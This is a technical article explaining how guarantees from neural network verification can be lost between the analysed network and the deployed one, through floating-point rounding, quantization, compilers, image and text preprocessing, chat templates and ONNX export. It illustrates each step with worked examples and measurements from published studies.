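# When the verified neural network is not the one that runs: how guarantees are lost between analysis and deployment

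## The analysed network, the running network and the steps between them

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a trained network has a stated property. A proof covers every input in a set, whereas a test covers only the inputs that somebody chose to try.

A verification proof applies to one exactly specified network, and the running network is usually a different one. Engineers convert the trained network to another file format, store its numbers with fewer bits, compile it for a particular chip and run it with whatever software their service uses. Each step can change the outputs, so a property that holds for the analysed network can fail for the running one even when the proof is correct.

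### What a verifier proves

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and applies a simple function to each result. This function is often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In an image classifier, the input holds pixel values and the output holds one score per class. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, and the margin is the difference between the two highest scores. Training sets the weights and biases, together written θ.

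Researchers study one property more than any other: robustness. Changes to an image that no person would notice can switch a network's answer, so the question is whether every input x′ within a distance ε of a given input x keeps the class of x:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x).

Other properties come from the engineers who design a system. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's oldest benchmark, an aircraft controller that takes five measurements of a nearby plane and recommends whether to turn. One property to prove is that the controller never advises "clear of conflict" when the other plane is straight ahead and approaching.

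A verifier is a program that tries to settle such questions. One common method passes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. If a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its weight is 2, the product lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The program combines these ranges layer by layer until it has a range for every score. If the right class's range lies entirely above the range of every other class, no input in the set can change the answer. Other verifiers turn the layers into a system of constraints and search for a counterexample.

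Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the usual definitions, in which a verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. Completeness is hard to achieve because the robustness problem is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Many verifiers are therefore designed to be sound but not complete.

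### The theoretical model and the deployed model

Soundness is always relative to a particular network, and Szász and colleagues distinguish two networks it could refer to. The theoretical model, f(x; θ), is the network as a mathematical function over the real numbers, with exact arithmetic. The deployed model, r(x; θ, E), is the same network as computed in a deployment environment E, which includes everything that affects the arithmetic, such as the number format, the hardware, the libraries and the order of additions. In some environments that order varies from run to run, so r(x; θ, E) is a set of possible outputs.

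The deployed question is harder than the theoretical one because a proof has to cover every input near x that the machine can represent and every output that E can produce for each of those inputs. Nearly all verifiers address only the theoretical question, which is about f. Szász and colleagues call soundness for r "practical soundness" and prove that soundness for f does not imply it.

### From trained weights to an answer

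The first step is input handling. Before a photograph reaches the network, ordinary code resizes it and rescales its pixel values. The proof covers a set of lists of numbers, so a different resizing routine can turn the same photograph into a list outside the set. Cordeiro and colleagues call the mismatch between meaningful inputs and the numbers that represent them the embedding gap. For instance, a yes-or-no switch becomes 0.0 or 1.0, but the query to the verifier usually allows every value in between, including values like 0.97 that match no setting of the switch.

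Developers then export the network from the framework in which they trained it, often PyTorch, to an exchange format. The most common is ONNX, which lists the network's operations as a graph. The field's annual contest also uses ONNX (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*), so a proof is typically about the exported file, not the original program. One export method records only the operations that ran in a single trial, which can lose a branch that the trial did not take (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026, *TorchLean*). The ONNX file also does not specify the order of additions.

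Quantization comes next in many deployments. It stores the weights, and often the intermediate results, with fewer bits, typically as 8-bit integers (INT8) instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. This rounds the weights, so θ itself changes.

A compiler then translates the graph into code for a chip, and may merge layers, reorder steps or switch the number format. AWS's *Data Types*, the documentation for Amazon's own AI chips, describes a compiler that converts 32-bit models to a 16-bit format by default. On the Inferentia chip, the input data is also converted to 16 bits, and the output is converted back to 32. The caller sends and receives 32-bit numbers, so their format doesn't show that the network ran in a different one. Amazon expects minimal or no loss of accuracy but encourages users to measure it.

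On the chip, routines called kernels each carry out one or a few operations. A convolution, the basic operation of many image networks, can run as a plain loop, as a matrix multiplication, by Winograd's algorithm or through Fourier transforms. Cordeiro and colleagues note that software may choose among these methods automatically. All four give the same result in exact arithmetic, but their results can differ slightly in practice. The weights are stored in memory, where a hardware fault or an attacker can flip a bit and turn one weight into a very different number.

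The last step is serving, in which a server groups requests from many users into batches. *The Integer Alibi* (2026), a paper on quantized language models, reviews earlier work in which batch size, the number and type of GPUs, and numerical precision each changed a model's output even though the weights stayed the same. The operator may also update the weights, and the proof then applies to a network that is no longer running.

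Some environments give reproducible results. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) compares the internal results of a 7-billion-parameter language model on seven GPU products, with ten runs on each. The results matched to the last bit across repeated runs on the same product, and across products that share a chip architecture, such as the H100 and the H200. Fixing E can therefore remove much of the variation, though this experiment held the prompt and batch size constant within each comparison, and both vary on a busy server.

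### Floating-point numbers

Many of these changes result from how computers store numbers. Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation, with a significand for the digits and an exponent for the scale. Three floating-point formats are the most widely used.

| Format | Significand bits | Exponent bits | Approximate decimal digits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 24 | 8 | 8 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
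| fp16 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 65,504 |
| bf16 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

A result that falls between two representable numbers rounds to one of them, normally the nearer. The gaps widen as the numbers grow. *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic* (Higham, 2020) lists 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 as consecutive bf16 numbers, so adding 100 to 65,536 in bf16 gives 65,536.

Rounding makes the order of additions matter. In fp32, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, and 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216. So (1 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while 1 + (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) gives 1. One score in a network may be the sum of thousands of products, and a GPU splits that sum among units working in parallel, so the order can depend on the chip, the library and the batch.

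Rounding can also break a property that is true in exact arithmetic. The function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never falls as x rises. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) evaluate it in fp32 in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. When x rises from 15 to about 15.000003, the output falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. A proof that relied on SoftSign never falling would be correct for f but wrong for r.

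### When a proof carries over

A proof about f can still protect r if the two stay close enough together. Suppose a verifier has shown that, for every input in a set S, the score of class c exceeds every other score by at least m. Suppose also that, for every input in S, each deployed score lies within δ of the theoretical one. In the worst case the deployed score of c comes out δ too low and the score of some rival j comes out δ too high. So

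r_c(x) − r_j(x) ≥ (f_c(x) − δ) − (f_j(x) + δ) ≥ m − 2δ,

and the class cannot change as long as m > 2δ.

With m = 0.50 and δ = 0.01, a margin of at least 0.48 survives. With m = 0.015 and the same δ, the margin is below 2δ and the guarantee fails. Theoretical scores of 3.015 and 3.000 could come out as 3.005 and 3.010, so that the rival wins. A "yes" to the robustness question shows only that the margin is above zero, which doesn't guarantee the result for any nonzero δ. For the result to survive deployment, the verifier has to prove a margin above 2δ, so the user needs to know δ.

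δ is easy to measure at particular inputs. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted five public models with four widely used tools and compared every decision with the PyTorch original. Across the 34 conversions that kept strict fp32 arithmetic, the largest difference in any score was 0.0045, and none of the 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences changed class. On those inputs, a margin of 0.009 would have been enough to keep the class unchanged.

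The condition, however, needs a δ that holds for every input in S. If x is a 784-pixel image with 256 brightness levels and each pixel can change by up to a tenth of the full scale, S contains more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ images, which is too many to test one by one. We also cannot assume that the error measured at x barely changes nearby, because rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two inputs, however close they are.

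*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) calculates a worst-case bound on the rounding error layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most α, and its own rounding adds at most β, so the bound follows the rule D_new = α · D_old + β. For example, with α = 2 and β = 0.001 in every layer, the bound is 0.255 after eight layers and 4.095 after twelve, even if the true error never exceeds a few thousandths.

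Murray's final check is a version of the 2δ condition. It takes the deployed network's margin at x and subtracts the most that the exact margin can fall within distance ε, the worst error at x and the worst error anywhere in the surrounding ball. The class is safe if the result is positive. On five of Murray's six fp32 models, the two error terms reduced the share of certified test inputs by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points. On the sixth, a classifier of small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, then recovered to 33.0% when Murray tightened the bounds with measurements from a more precise run. At fp16 the check certified no inputs because this bound on δ is too loose, so the result is not evidence that the fp16 networks are fragile.

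### Bounded drift and wrong computations

The margin condition can account for drift, meaning small differences with a known limit δ. It doesn't help when a step computes the wrong thing, because then no useful δ exists.

Rane's INT8 conversions include both cases. One recipe changed 2.4% of the decisions of ResNet 50, a standard image classifier, and left its accuracy almost the same. The changes fell mainly on images where the original network's top scores were close. In a typical case, the original gave golden retriever a probability of 0.14 and cocker spaniel 0.12, while the converted network chose the spaniel by 0.16 to 0.12, so the drift exceeded the margin. A different recipe changed 98% of the decisions of another classifier, EfficientNet B0, which must include confident ones, and its accuracy collapsed. Some errors of this kind are simple. For example, one converter's INT8 recipe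 returns scores as coded integers, and a program that reads them without rescaling gets meaningless values.

Hardware can also compute incorrectly. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) assembled 100,000 artificial models from pieces of about 4,000 real ones and ran them on accelerators from five vendors. Within a small tolerance, the outputs matched those from NVIDIA's chip in 99.8% of cases on AMD, 99.6% on Intel, 95% on Huawei and 86% on Apple's Mac. Some of the disagreement came from instruction scheduling and some from flawed implementations of individual operators. Random models with random inputs tend to expose faults, so disagreement would probably be rarer for an ordinary trained network.

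An accuracy test will usually expose a gross error like EfficientNet's but miss drift like ResNet's. A faulty operator that matters only on rare inputs can escape both the accuracy test and the margin condition, so it is the hardest case for anyone relying on a proof.

### Names for the gap, and a wider objection

Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early warning in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They built inputs that refuted the answers of two verifiers and complained that the field had given rounding too little attention. Cordeiro and colleagues named the wider problem the implementation gap. They complain that most verification papers prove something about an ONNX file and silently assume that it also holds for the implementation. Conversely, a counterexample to the theoretical model may not exist in the floating-point one. George and colleagues describe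 a semantic gap, and stress that a certificate for the wrong padding rule is still valid, but for a computation that nobody intended.

Sceptics of formal verification as a route to AI safety argue more broadly that a proof applies only to a model of the world, not to the world itself. They criticise the proposal to pair an AI system with a mathematical world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the world model matches reality closely enough.

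The implementation gap is a narrower and more tractable case of the same difficulty. Nobody can write down an exact description of a city street or a human body, but a deployed network is a program, and published standards specify most of its arithmetic. One can in principle describe E completely and prove things about r directly, but a real E may include kernels whose source code the vendor keeps private and an order of additions that changes from one run to the next.

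## Image preprocessing, tokenizers and other input handling

A proof about a network usually starts at its input tensor, the array of numbers that enters the first layer. Verifiers rarely model the code that converts a photograph, a sensor reading or a string of text into that tensor.

### From a photograph to a tensor

A photograph often arrives as a JPEG file, which stores the picture as a sum of cosine patterns. The formula for turning the patterns back into pixels is fixed, but some libraries use a faster approximation. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of differences between training and deployment systems, reports that common libraries such as Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg return different pixel values for the same file. Many hardware decoders produce a video format that stores brightness separately from colour, and converting it to red, green and blue (RGB) gives a slightly different picture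 from decoding straight to RGB.

The next step shrinks the picture to the size the network expects, often 224 × 224. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies the closest original pixel, while bilinear resizing takes a weighted average of the four closest. When a photograph 2,000 pixels wide shrinks to 224, each new pixel covers about nine original columns, but plain bilinear resizing uses only two of them. According to *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026), Pillow, JAX and PyTorch's antialiased mode widen the averaging window as the picture shrinks, whereas scikit-image blurs the picture first. Two functions named "bilinear" can therefore return different pictures from the same input.

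The code then arranges the colour channels and rescales the values. The expected channel order and value range vary by network. According to *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021), MobileNet takes RGB values between −1 and 1, VGG takes the blue channel first, and DenseNet takes values between 0 and 1. Using the wrong convention causes no error message, because the tensor still has the right shape. An image scaled to the wrong range is in effect washed out, and the app seems to work but performs less well.

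A robustness proof can cover some of these differences. Suppose the proof holds for every tensor within ε of a reference tensor, and the deployed code changes no value by more than η. If η is less than ε, the deployed tensor is still inside the proved region, and the proof also covers other disturbances of up to ε − η. For example, if two decoders differ by at most 2 brightness levels, a certificate for 8 levels still covers other disturbances of up to 6 levels. Differences between resizing methods can easily exceed ε. Halfway between a black pixel and a white one, nearest-neighbour resizing gives 0 or 255 and bilinear resizing gives about 128, a difference of about 127 levels.

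### Measured losses

*SysNoise* tested 26 image classifiers on ImageNet photographs, using different libraries from those used in training. Qiu and colleagues ran classifiers on Pixel phones and introduced one preprocessing bug at a time. Both studies measured the loss in accuracy in percentage points.

| Mismatch | Source | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG decoder | *SysNoise* | 0.1 to 2.0 |
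| Colour conversion | *SysNoise* | 0.05 to 1.2 |
| Resizing method, average over methods | *SysNoise* | 0.2 to 4.0 (worst single case 9.3) |
| Resizing method, on phones | Qiu and colleagues | 1 to 3 |
| Channel order | Qiu and colleagues | 7 to 19 |
| Value range | Qiu and colleagues | up to 20 |
| Picture rotated by 90 degrees | Qiu and colleagues | 21 to 39 |

Small accuracy losses come from legitimate differences between libraries, while large ones come from bugs. In one *SysNoise* experiment, a ResNet-50 trained with Pillow's bilinear resizing scored 76.6% when tested with the same function, 75.3% with OpenCV's bilinear resizing and 72.1% with OpenCV's nearest-neighbour method. Small networks lost the most accuracy. The worst case was a network built for microcontrollers, where developers are least likely to have the training library available.

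The effect of these differences also depends on the task. For networks that locate objects in a scene, the choice of decoder made almost no difference, but resizing still mattered. Qiu and colleagues found that speech recognisers also lost considerable accuracy when an app scaled the spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, differently from the training code.

As with Rane's INT8 version of ResNet 50, the share of answers that changed is probably larger than the drop in accuracy, and every changed answer matters to a proof.

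Adversarial training trains a network on deliberately disturbed images so that it resists small pixel changes. *SysNoise* tested two networks trained this way, and they lost more accuracy than ordinary ones under different decoders and resizers. Robustness to a small change in every pixel evidently does not carry over to large changes along edges.

### Rescaling ε

The last arithmetic step before many networks is normalization, which subtracts a mean μ from each pixel value p and divides by a standard deviation σ:

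x = (p − μ) / σ.

Normalization turns a change of ε in the pixel value p into a change of ε/σ in the normalized value x. Suppose we want to prove that no change of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255 alters the class. If p is scaled to between 0 and 1, ε is 8/255, or 0.0314. For a channel with σ = 0.229, the verifier needs a radius of 0.0314 / 0.229 = 0.137 around x.

If somebody passes 0.0314 to the verifier instead, the proof covers a pixel change of only 0.0314 × 0.229 = 0.0072, or about 1.8/255. Stored pixels take whole-number levels, so the certificate covers a change of one level instead of eight, and each colour value can take 3 values instead of 17. The proof is valid for the tensor, but the label "ε = 8/255" is wrong for the photograph. The verifier's output does not reveal the mistake, and the results look better because robustness is easier to prove over a smaller region.

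The usual ImageNet values of σ differ by channel (0.229, 0.224 and 0.225), so the correct radius differs too. A verifier that accepts only one radius has to use the largest of the three.

Resizing can also increase ε. At the midpoint between two pixels, a common bicubic filter weights the four nearest pixels in a row by −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. If each pixel changes by 8 levels in the worst direction, the result changes by 8 × 20/16 = 10 levels. A certificate for 8 levels around the resized image therefore does not cover all 8-level changes to the original photograph.

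### Different photographs, identical tensors

Resizing also discards information. If it averages pairs of pixels, the pairs (10, 20) and (20, 10) both become 15. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) used this to build pairs of images that have different correct answers to the same question but reach a vision-language model as exactly the same tensor. The resizing code they studied uses integer weights, so they could write it as an integer matrix and search for changes to an image that the matrix maps to zero, and so leave the resized image the same. Their method reached a definite answer for all 20 resizing configurations they screened, and could build such pairs for 17 of them.

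For a pair like this, a proof about one image's tensor is also a proof about the other's. The network gives both photographs the same provably stable answer, which is wrong for one of them. The pairs are artificial, so they provide little evidence of how often ordinary photographs collide, but they show that no analysis starting at the tensor can detect the problem. Preprocessing has already removed the detail that determines the correct answer.

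### From a string to tokens

A language model's tokenizer splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The model's first layer looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each number. In a chat system, a template joins the messages into one sequence before tokenization. It adds special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and often a system prompt with general instructions.

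Errors in the template can make a model malfunction even when its weights are intact. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the blog of the open-source serving engine vLLM, compares Kimi K2 on vLLM with the same model on the API of its developer, Moonshot AI. The test counted valid tool calls, which are structured messages a model uses to ask a program to act. With about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's API produced 1,286 valid calls and vLLM produced 218.

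The main cause was that the prompt lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. As a security measure, vLLM passes a template only the arguments that the template explicitly declares, and Kimi's template did not declare the one that adds this marker. The prompt therefore ended after the user's message, and the model continued the text instead of replying. Another error inserted a fragment of code into the prompt wherever an earlier message was empty. vLLM also rejected tool calls whose identifiers differed slightly from the expected format. Repairs, mainly to the template, raised the count to about 1,000. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that the request had not offered, which Moonshot's service blocks with a separate component.

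A template's output can also change without anybody editing the template. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same prompts on three types of GPU to test ReproFuse, their system for making the results match. Llama 3.2's template inserts the current date into the system prompt, so when a set of runs continued past midnight, some GPUs received one date and some the next. Up to 37.60% of prompts then diverged between GPUs, where otherwise none would have. The pattern looked like a hardware effect, and it also appeared between repeated runs with different random seeds. Cooper and colleagues used a fixed date for all their reported experiments.

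This template also affects safety evaluations. Because it inserts the current date, an evaluation run on Monday uses different token sequences from those the model receives on Tuesday. The date probably makes little difference to most answers, but a proof about one exact token sequence does not cover the sequence produced from the same prompt the next day.

### Text that changes when the system reads it back

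In a conversation, the application usually resends the whole history as text at every turn, and the server tokenizes it again. The new tokens can differ from the ones the model generated. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "having", which a model produced as "h" and "aving" and the tokenizer later split into "hav" and "ing". The paper also describes mismatches caused by templates that treat old messages differently from new ones, as when a Qwen template removes the marker that opened the model's earlier reasoning. Another cause it describes is software that handles tool calls, which may repair or reformat the calls and so change the text itself.

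Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often the "having" kind of change occurs. They sampled 2,048 answers from each of four models in each of three settings, then decoded and re-encoded every answer. For the smallest model on school mathematics problems, 4.1% to 5.2% of answers had different tokens afterwards. In every other setting the share was at most 0.39%, and at most 0.08% of all tokens differed in any setting. The other two causes produced changes more often in a few cases that Dong and Qin built by hand. Reapplying a template preserved the text in two of six conversations, and reformatting a tool call preserved it in none of nine.

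These changes matter most in reinforcement learning, where a trainer adjusts the model according to the tokens it produced. *AT²PO* (2026) traced unstable training of a 4-billion-parameter model mainly to re-tokenization, and removed this drift by keeping the original token numbers. Dong and Qin found a milder effect when they deliberately split a tenth of the tokens. The model trained on the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 paired runs, but the average difference in accuracy was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The two results need not conflict, since the *AT²PO* training involved tool calls, which introduce the more damaging causes of token changes.

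How text is split into tokens can also affect safety. Dong and Qin cite earlier work in which a model refused an unsafe request in its usual tokenization but answered the same request in an unusual one. An evaluation that sends only text never tests these unusual tokenizations.

### Proofs about embeddings and claims about strings

Verifiers need a continuous region of inputs, but text is discrete. The standard solution is to prove a property for every point near a sentence's embeddings. That region may contain no other sentence's embeddings, in which case the proof does not cover any similar sentences.

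*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of small language models when every embedding coordinate can move by up to 0.001 or 0.002. In BERT-tiny, one of those models, the two closest tokens are 0.030 apart. Replacing any token therefore moves the embedding at least 15 times further than the proof allows, so the proof covers no string except the original. The proofs are still useful for their purpose of studying how parts of the network behave near an input. In GPT-2, for instance, they showed that of two attention heads that earlier work had given the same role, one kept its behaviour under small disturbances and the other lost it almost at once.

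Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, found that small regions are easy to verify but contain few or no other sentences, and that larger regions contain more but are harder to verify. They did better by rephrasing a sentence several times and drawing a tilted box around the embeddings of all the versions. These boxes were easier to verify and more likely to contain new sentences with the same meaning.

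Even then, a region can contain sentences with the wrong meaning. One task was to recognise when a user asks whether the chatbot is human. A language model asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is a different question. If its embedding falls inside the region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly treat it as asking whether the chatbot is human.

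A claim about strings has to specify which strings it covers. If each of 50 words has five allowed choices, there are 5⁵⁰, or about 10³⁵, possible sentences, which is too many to test. A verifier can instead enclose the five embeddings at each position in a box and prove the property for every combination. The result holds for all the strings, provided that each choice takes up the same number of tokens, because an extra token shifts everything after it. Unrestricted text is harder to verify. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) calls full certification over tokens intractable and finds that most single-token replacements move the embedding further than the radius it certifies.

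### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy for images is to put the preprocessing inside the network that the verifier analyses. Normalization is a multiplication and an addition, so it can become the first layer, and ε then refers to pixels. Resizing to a fixed size is also linear, apart from rounding at the end, so the verifier can include it, but the problem becomes larger. A 12-megapixel photograph has 36 million colour values, compared with 150,528 for a 224 × 224 image. JPEG decoding is harder to include, and a tokenizer cannot be included this way because it maps strings to whole numbers. The deployed system also has to run this combined network. If the app still calls its own resizing function, or the export changes the resizing rule, the verified and deployed computations will differ again.

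Where the code must stay outside the model, engineers can keep it fixed and check that it has not changed. They can record the versions of the libraries, the settings and the template, and compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. A hash of the template file does not always reveal a change in the prompts. In the runs that Cooper and colleagues describe, Llama's template file was the same on both days but the prompts differed. The vLLM post recommends inspecting the final token numbers, and Cakiroglu and colleagues hash everything that the image processor passes to the model, including data types and shapes. They altered each field in turn to confirm that the hash changed, but the method still assumes that their list of fields is complete.

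For generated text, the corresponding step is to keep the token numbers instead of rebuilding them from the text. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training system, the server stores the tokens that the model sampled and ignores any that the application supplies. But He and colleagues point out that if the model generated its next answer from a re-tokenized history, a trainer that substitutes the original tokens trains on a prompt the model never received. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, replaces the text template with a program that builds the token sequence directly. The program treats anything from users and tools as ordinary text, so a user cannot create a control token by typing its name.

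Training can make the network less sensitive to these choices. When *SysNoise* trained a ResNet-50 with randomly chosen resizing methods, its accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.4% across six of them. Such training reduces the average loss of accuracy but does not bound the effect on a particular image.

End-to-end testing can find mistakes that nobody thought to fix in advance. Qiu and colleagues' tool records the data at each stage on the phone, replays the same inputs through a reference pipeline and compares the two. If the tensors match once the red and blue channels are swapped, the tool reports a channel-order bug. It added at most 3 milliseconds per image in their tests. The comparison depends on a correct reference, which app developers often have to write themselves, sometimes with the same wrong assumptions they made in the app. Like any test, it can show that the preprocessing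 is wrong but cannot extend a proof about the network to all photographs.

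## Exporting the network and converting its format

A trained network starts as a program, usually in Python, that can contain loops, branches and calls to other libraries. Verifiers rarely read this program because they need a fixed graph of known operations, which an exported ONNX file provides. The deployed software often starts from the same file but may interpret it differently.

*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) describes the stages of a typical converter. It loads the model as a graph, replaces each operation with ONNX equivalents, simplifies the result, writes the file and checks it. Some operations need more than one ONNX operator. For example, PyTorch's `max` returns both the largest value in each row and its position, so the converter replaces it with two ONNX operators.

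### Tracing

Many exporters load the model by tracing, the method mentioned earlier that records only the operations of a single run on an example input. Consider this small program:

```python
def f(x):
    if x.sum() > 0:
        return 2 * x
    return -x
```

Suppose we trace the program with the input (1, 2). The sum is 3, so the program takes the first branch, and the exported graph contains only a doubling. For the input (−3, 1), the sum is −2, so the program returns (3, −1), but the graph returns (−6, 2). A verifier could correctly prove that the graph's first output is negative whenever its first input is negative, but the program violates that property on this input.

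ONNX can represent a branch with its If operator, so the loss comes from tracing, not from the format. Tracing can also mishandle loops. If a loop runs once per word, tracing copies its body once for each word in the example sentence, so the graph has too few copies for a longer sentence.

A few test inputs may not expose the problem, because the program and the graph agree exactly on every input with a positive sum. Many image classifiers perform the same operations on every picture, so tracing loses nothing. The risk is greater for programs whose later steps depend on earlier results, such as a detector that processes each object it finds.

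### Operator sets

An ONNX file lists the operators to apply, with their inputs and settings, but usually not the operators' definitions. Those are set by a numbered version of an operator set, or opset. ONNX's specification requires every file to name the opsets it uses, and a runtime (a program that executes the file) must support all the operators in those opsets or reject the file.

The ONNX specification also forbids changing the meaning of a stable operator. Maintainers instead publish a new version under the same name, and older files keep the old meaning. The name "Resize" therefore refers to several different functions, and a tool needs the opset number to choose the right one. Jajal and colleagues counted 18 opsets by 2023, with 149 new operators and 217 updates to existing ones.

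Each tool's developers implement these definitions themselves, working from text, formulas and examples. The specification provides for a machine-readable document for each opset, but according to the specification, no known implementation processes such documents. ONNX supplies a file checker, but loading a file doesn't run it automatically. According to ONNX's security documentation, a file that passes the checker can still contain operators that break the specification.

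### Resizing

Many image networks enlarge their intermediate results, and ONNX represents this step with Resize. To fill each position in an enlarged row, a runtime must compute the corresponding position in the original row. ONNX's *Resize* (opset 19) defines six rules for this. Here are three of them, applied to doubling the row (1, 2) with linear interpolation. In the formulas, i is the new position counted from zero, s is the scale, and n and m are the old and new lengths.

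| Rule | Original position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| half_pixel (ONNX's default) | (i + 0.5) / s − 0.5 | 1, 1.25, 1.75, 2 |
| align_corners | i × (n − 1) / (m − 1) | 1, 1.33, 1.67, 2 |
| asymmetric | i / s | 1, 1.5, 2, 2 |

All three results have the same shape and look plausible. But if the two original values are 0 and 255, half_pixel gives about 64 in the second position and asymmetric gives about 128.

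In opset 10, Resize had no setting for the coordinate rule. Documentation for Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, lists only an interpolation method for that version and a choice of coordinate rule from opset 11. Defaults also differ between tools. NVIDIA's TensorRT, which runs networks on the company's GPUs, uses the asymmetric rule by default in its own resize layer. An importer that didn't set the rule would therefore produce the last row of the table for a file that relies on ONNX's default.

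Nearest-neighbour resizing also needs a rule for ties. When we stretch the row (1, 2) to seven values under half_pixel, the middle value falls exactly halfway between the two originals. ONNX's default rounds this tie down and gives 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, while round_prefer_ceil rounds it up and gives 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2.

Runtimes have got the rounding rules for resizing wrong. *Support Resize with 'asymmetric' transformation mode on HTP backend*, a change to the code that connects ONNX Runtime to Qualcomm's chips, describes a Qualcomm converter that uses one operation for all asymmetric nearest-neighbour resizing, whatever the rounding rule. That operation is accurate only for rounding down. If a file specifies rounding up, doubling (1, 2) should give 1, 2, 2, 2, but the converted version gives 1, 1, 2, 2.

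ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's widely used program for running ONNX files, had a subtler error. It used a standard function that rounds halves away from zero, so −0.5 became −1, whereas round_prefer_ceil requires 0. *Fix round_prefer_ceil nearest mode for negative halfway values in Resize op* corrected this in 2026. The error probably affected few networks, because the lowest position under half_pixel is 0.5/s − 0.5, which is always above −0.5.

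### Padding and Squeeze

Padding adds zeros around the edge of an input so that a convolution can process the border. When TensorFlow's "same" padding needs an odd number of zeros, it puts the extra one at the end, while a PyTorch convolution with a padding of 1 adds one zero at each end. Suppose a filter adds three neighbouring values and moves two positions at a time over the row (1, 2, 3, 4). TensorFlow's rule gives 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and 3 + 4 + 0 = 7, while PyTorch's gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 and 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. ONNX can record either choice as an explicit number of zeros at each end, but a converter that confuses the two conventions produces wrong values in an output of the correct shape.

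A change between opset versions can cause errors even when an operator's mathematics stays the same. Squeeze removes the dimensions of length 1 that are given in a list, or all of them if there is no list. Up to opset 12, the list was a fixed setting of the operator, and from opset 13 it is an input. Suppose an opset 13 file specifies removing only the first dimension of a 1 × 3 × 1 × 5 tensor, which should leave 3 × 1 × 5. A tool that checks only the old setting finds no list and produces a 3 × 5 tensor instead.

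Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Random Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers*, found version errors of this kind. Their tool, Isra, builds random valid networks and runs them through three compilers, TVM, Glow and SophGo. TVM implemented Squeeze incorrectly because the operator's specification differs between versions. SophGo's compiler supported only the older definitions of Unsqueeze, Split and Gemm (a matrix multiplication followed by an addition). All four bugs stopped the compiler with an error, so none silently produced a wrong answer. TVM also assumed a particular order of dimensions when it imported PRelu, a variant of ReLU, although ONNX requires no such order.

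### How often conversion goes wrong

A silent difference between the original and converted networks undermines a proof, whereas a crash during conversion does not, because no wrong network goes into service. The main studies counted both kinds of failure, although their samples are not directly comparable.

| Source | Sample | Crashes and other errors | Silent differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jajal and colleagues | 200 bug reports | 112 | 65 |
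| Jajal and colleagues | 2,724 conversions of real models | 131 | 20 |
| Jajal and colleagues | 3,544 conversions of synthetic models | 2,300 | 320 |
| Ren and colleagues | 33 compiler bugs | 29 | 4 |
| Louloudakis and Rajan | 130 models, after optimization | 12 | 34 |

Jajal and colleagues took their 200 reports from the ONNX converters for PyTorch and TensorFlow, 100 from each. About three quarters of the failures arose when the converter replaced the framework's operations with ONNX ones. The reports show which kinds of failure users noticed and developers fixed, but not how often conversion fails. Silent errors may be underrepresented, since a user has to compare outputs to notice one. Only 6 of the 100 PyTorch reports involved errors in the converter's algorithms, mostly in tracing, but this isn't strong evidence that dropped branches are rare, because users may not report them as bugs.

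Their direct test gives a better idea of the rate. They converted real models from the Hugging Face repository and compared the outputs before and after. In fewer than 1% of cases, the converted model ran but gave different outputs. For randomly generated networks the figure was 9%, or 26% of the converted networks that ran. They counted any difference above 10⁻⁷ as a mismatch. That is roughly the gap between neighbouring fp32 numbers near 1, so some of the mismatches may be ordinary rounding rather than wrong definitions.

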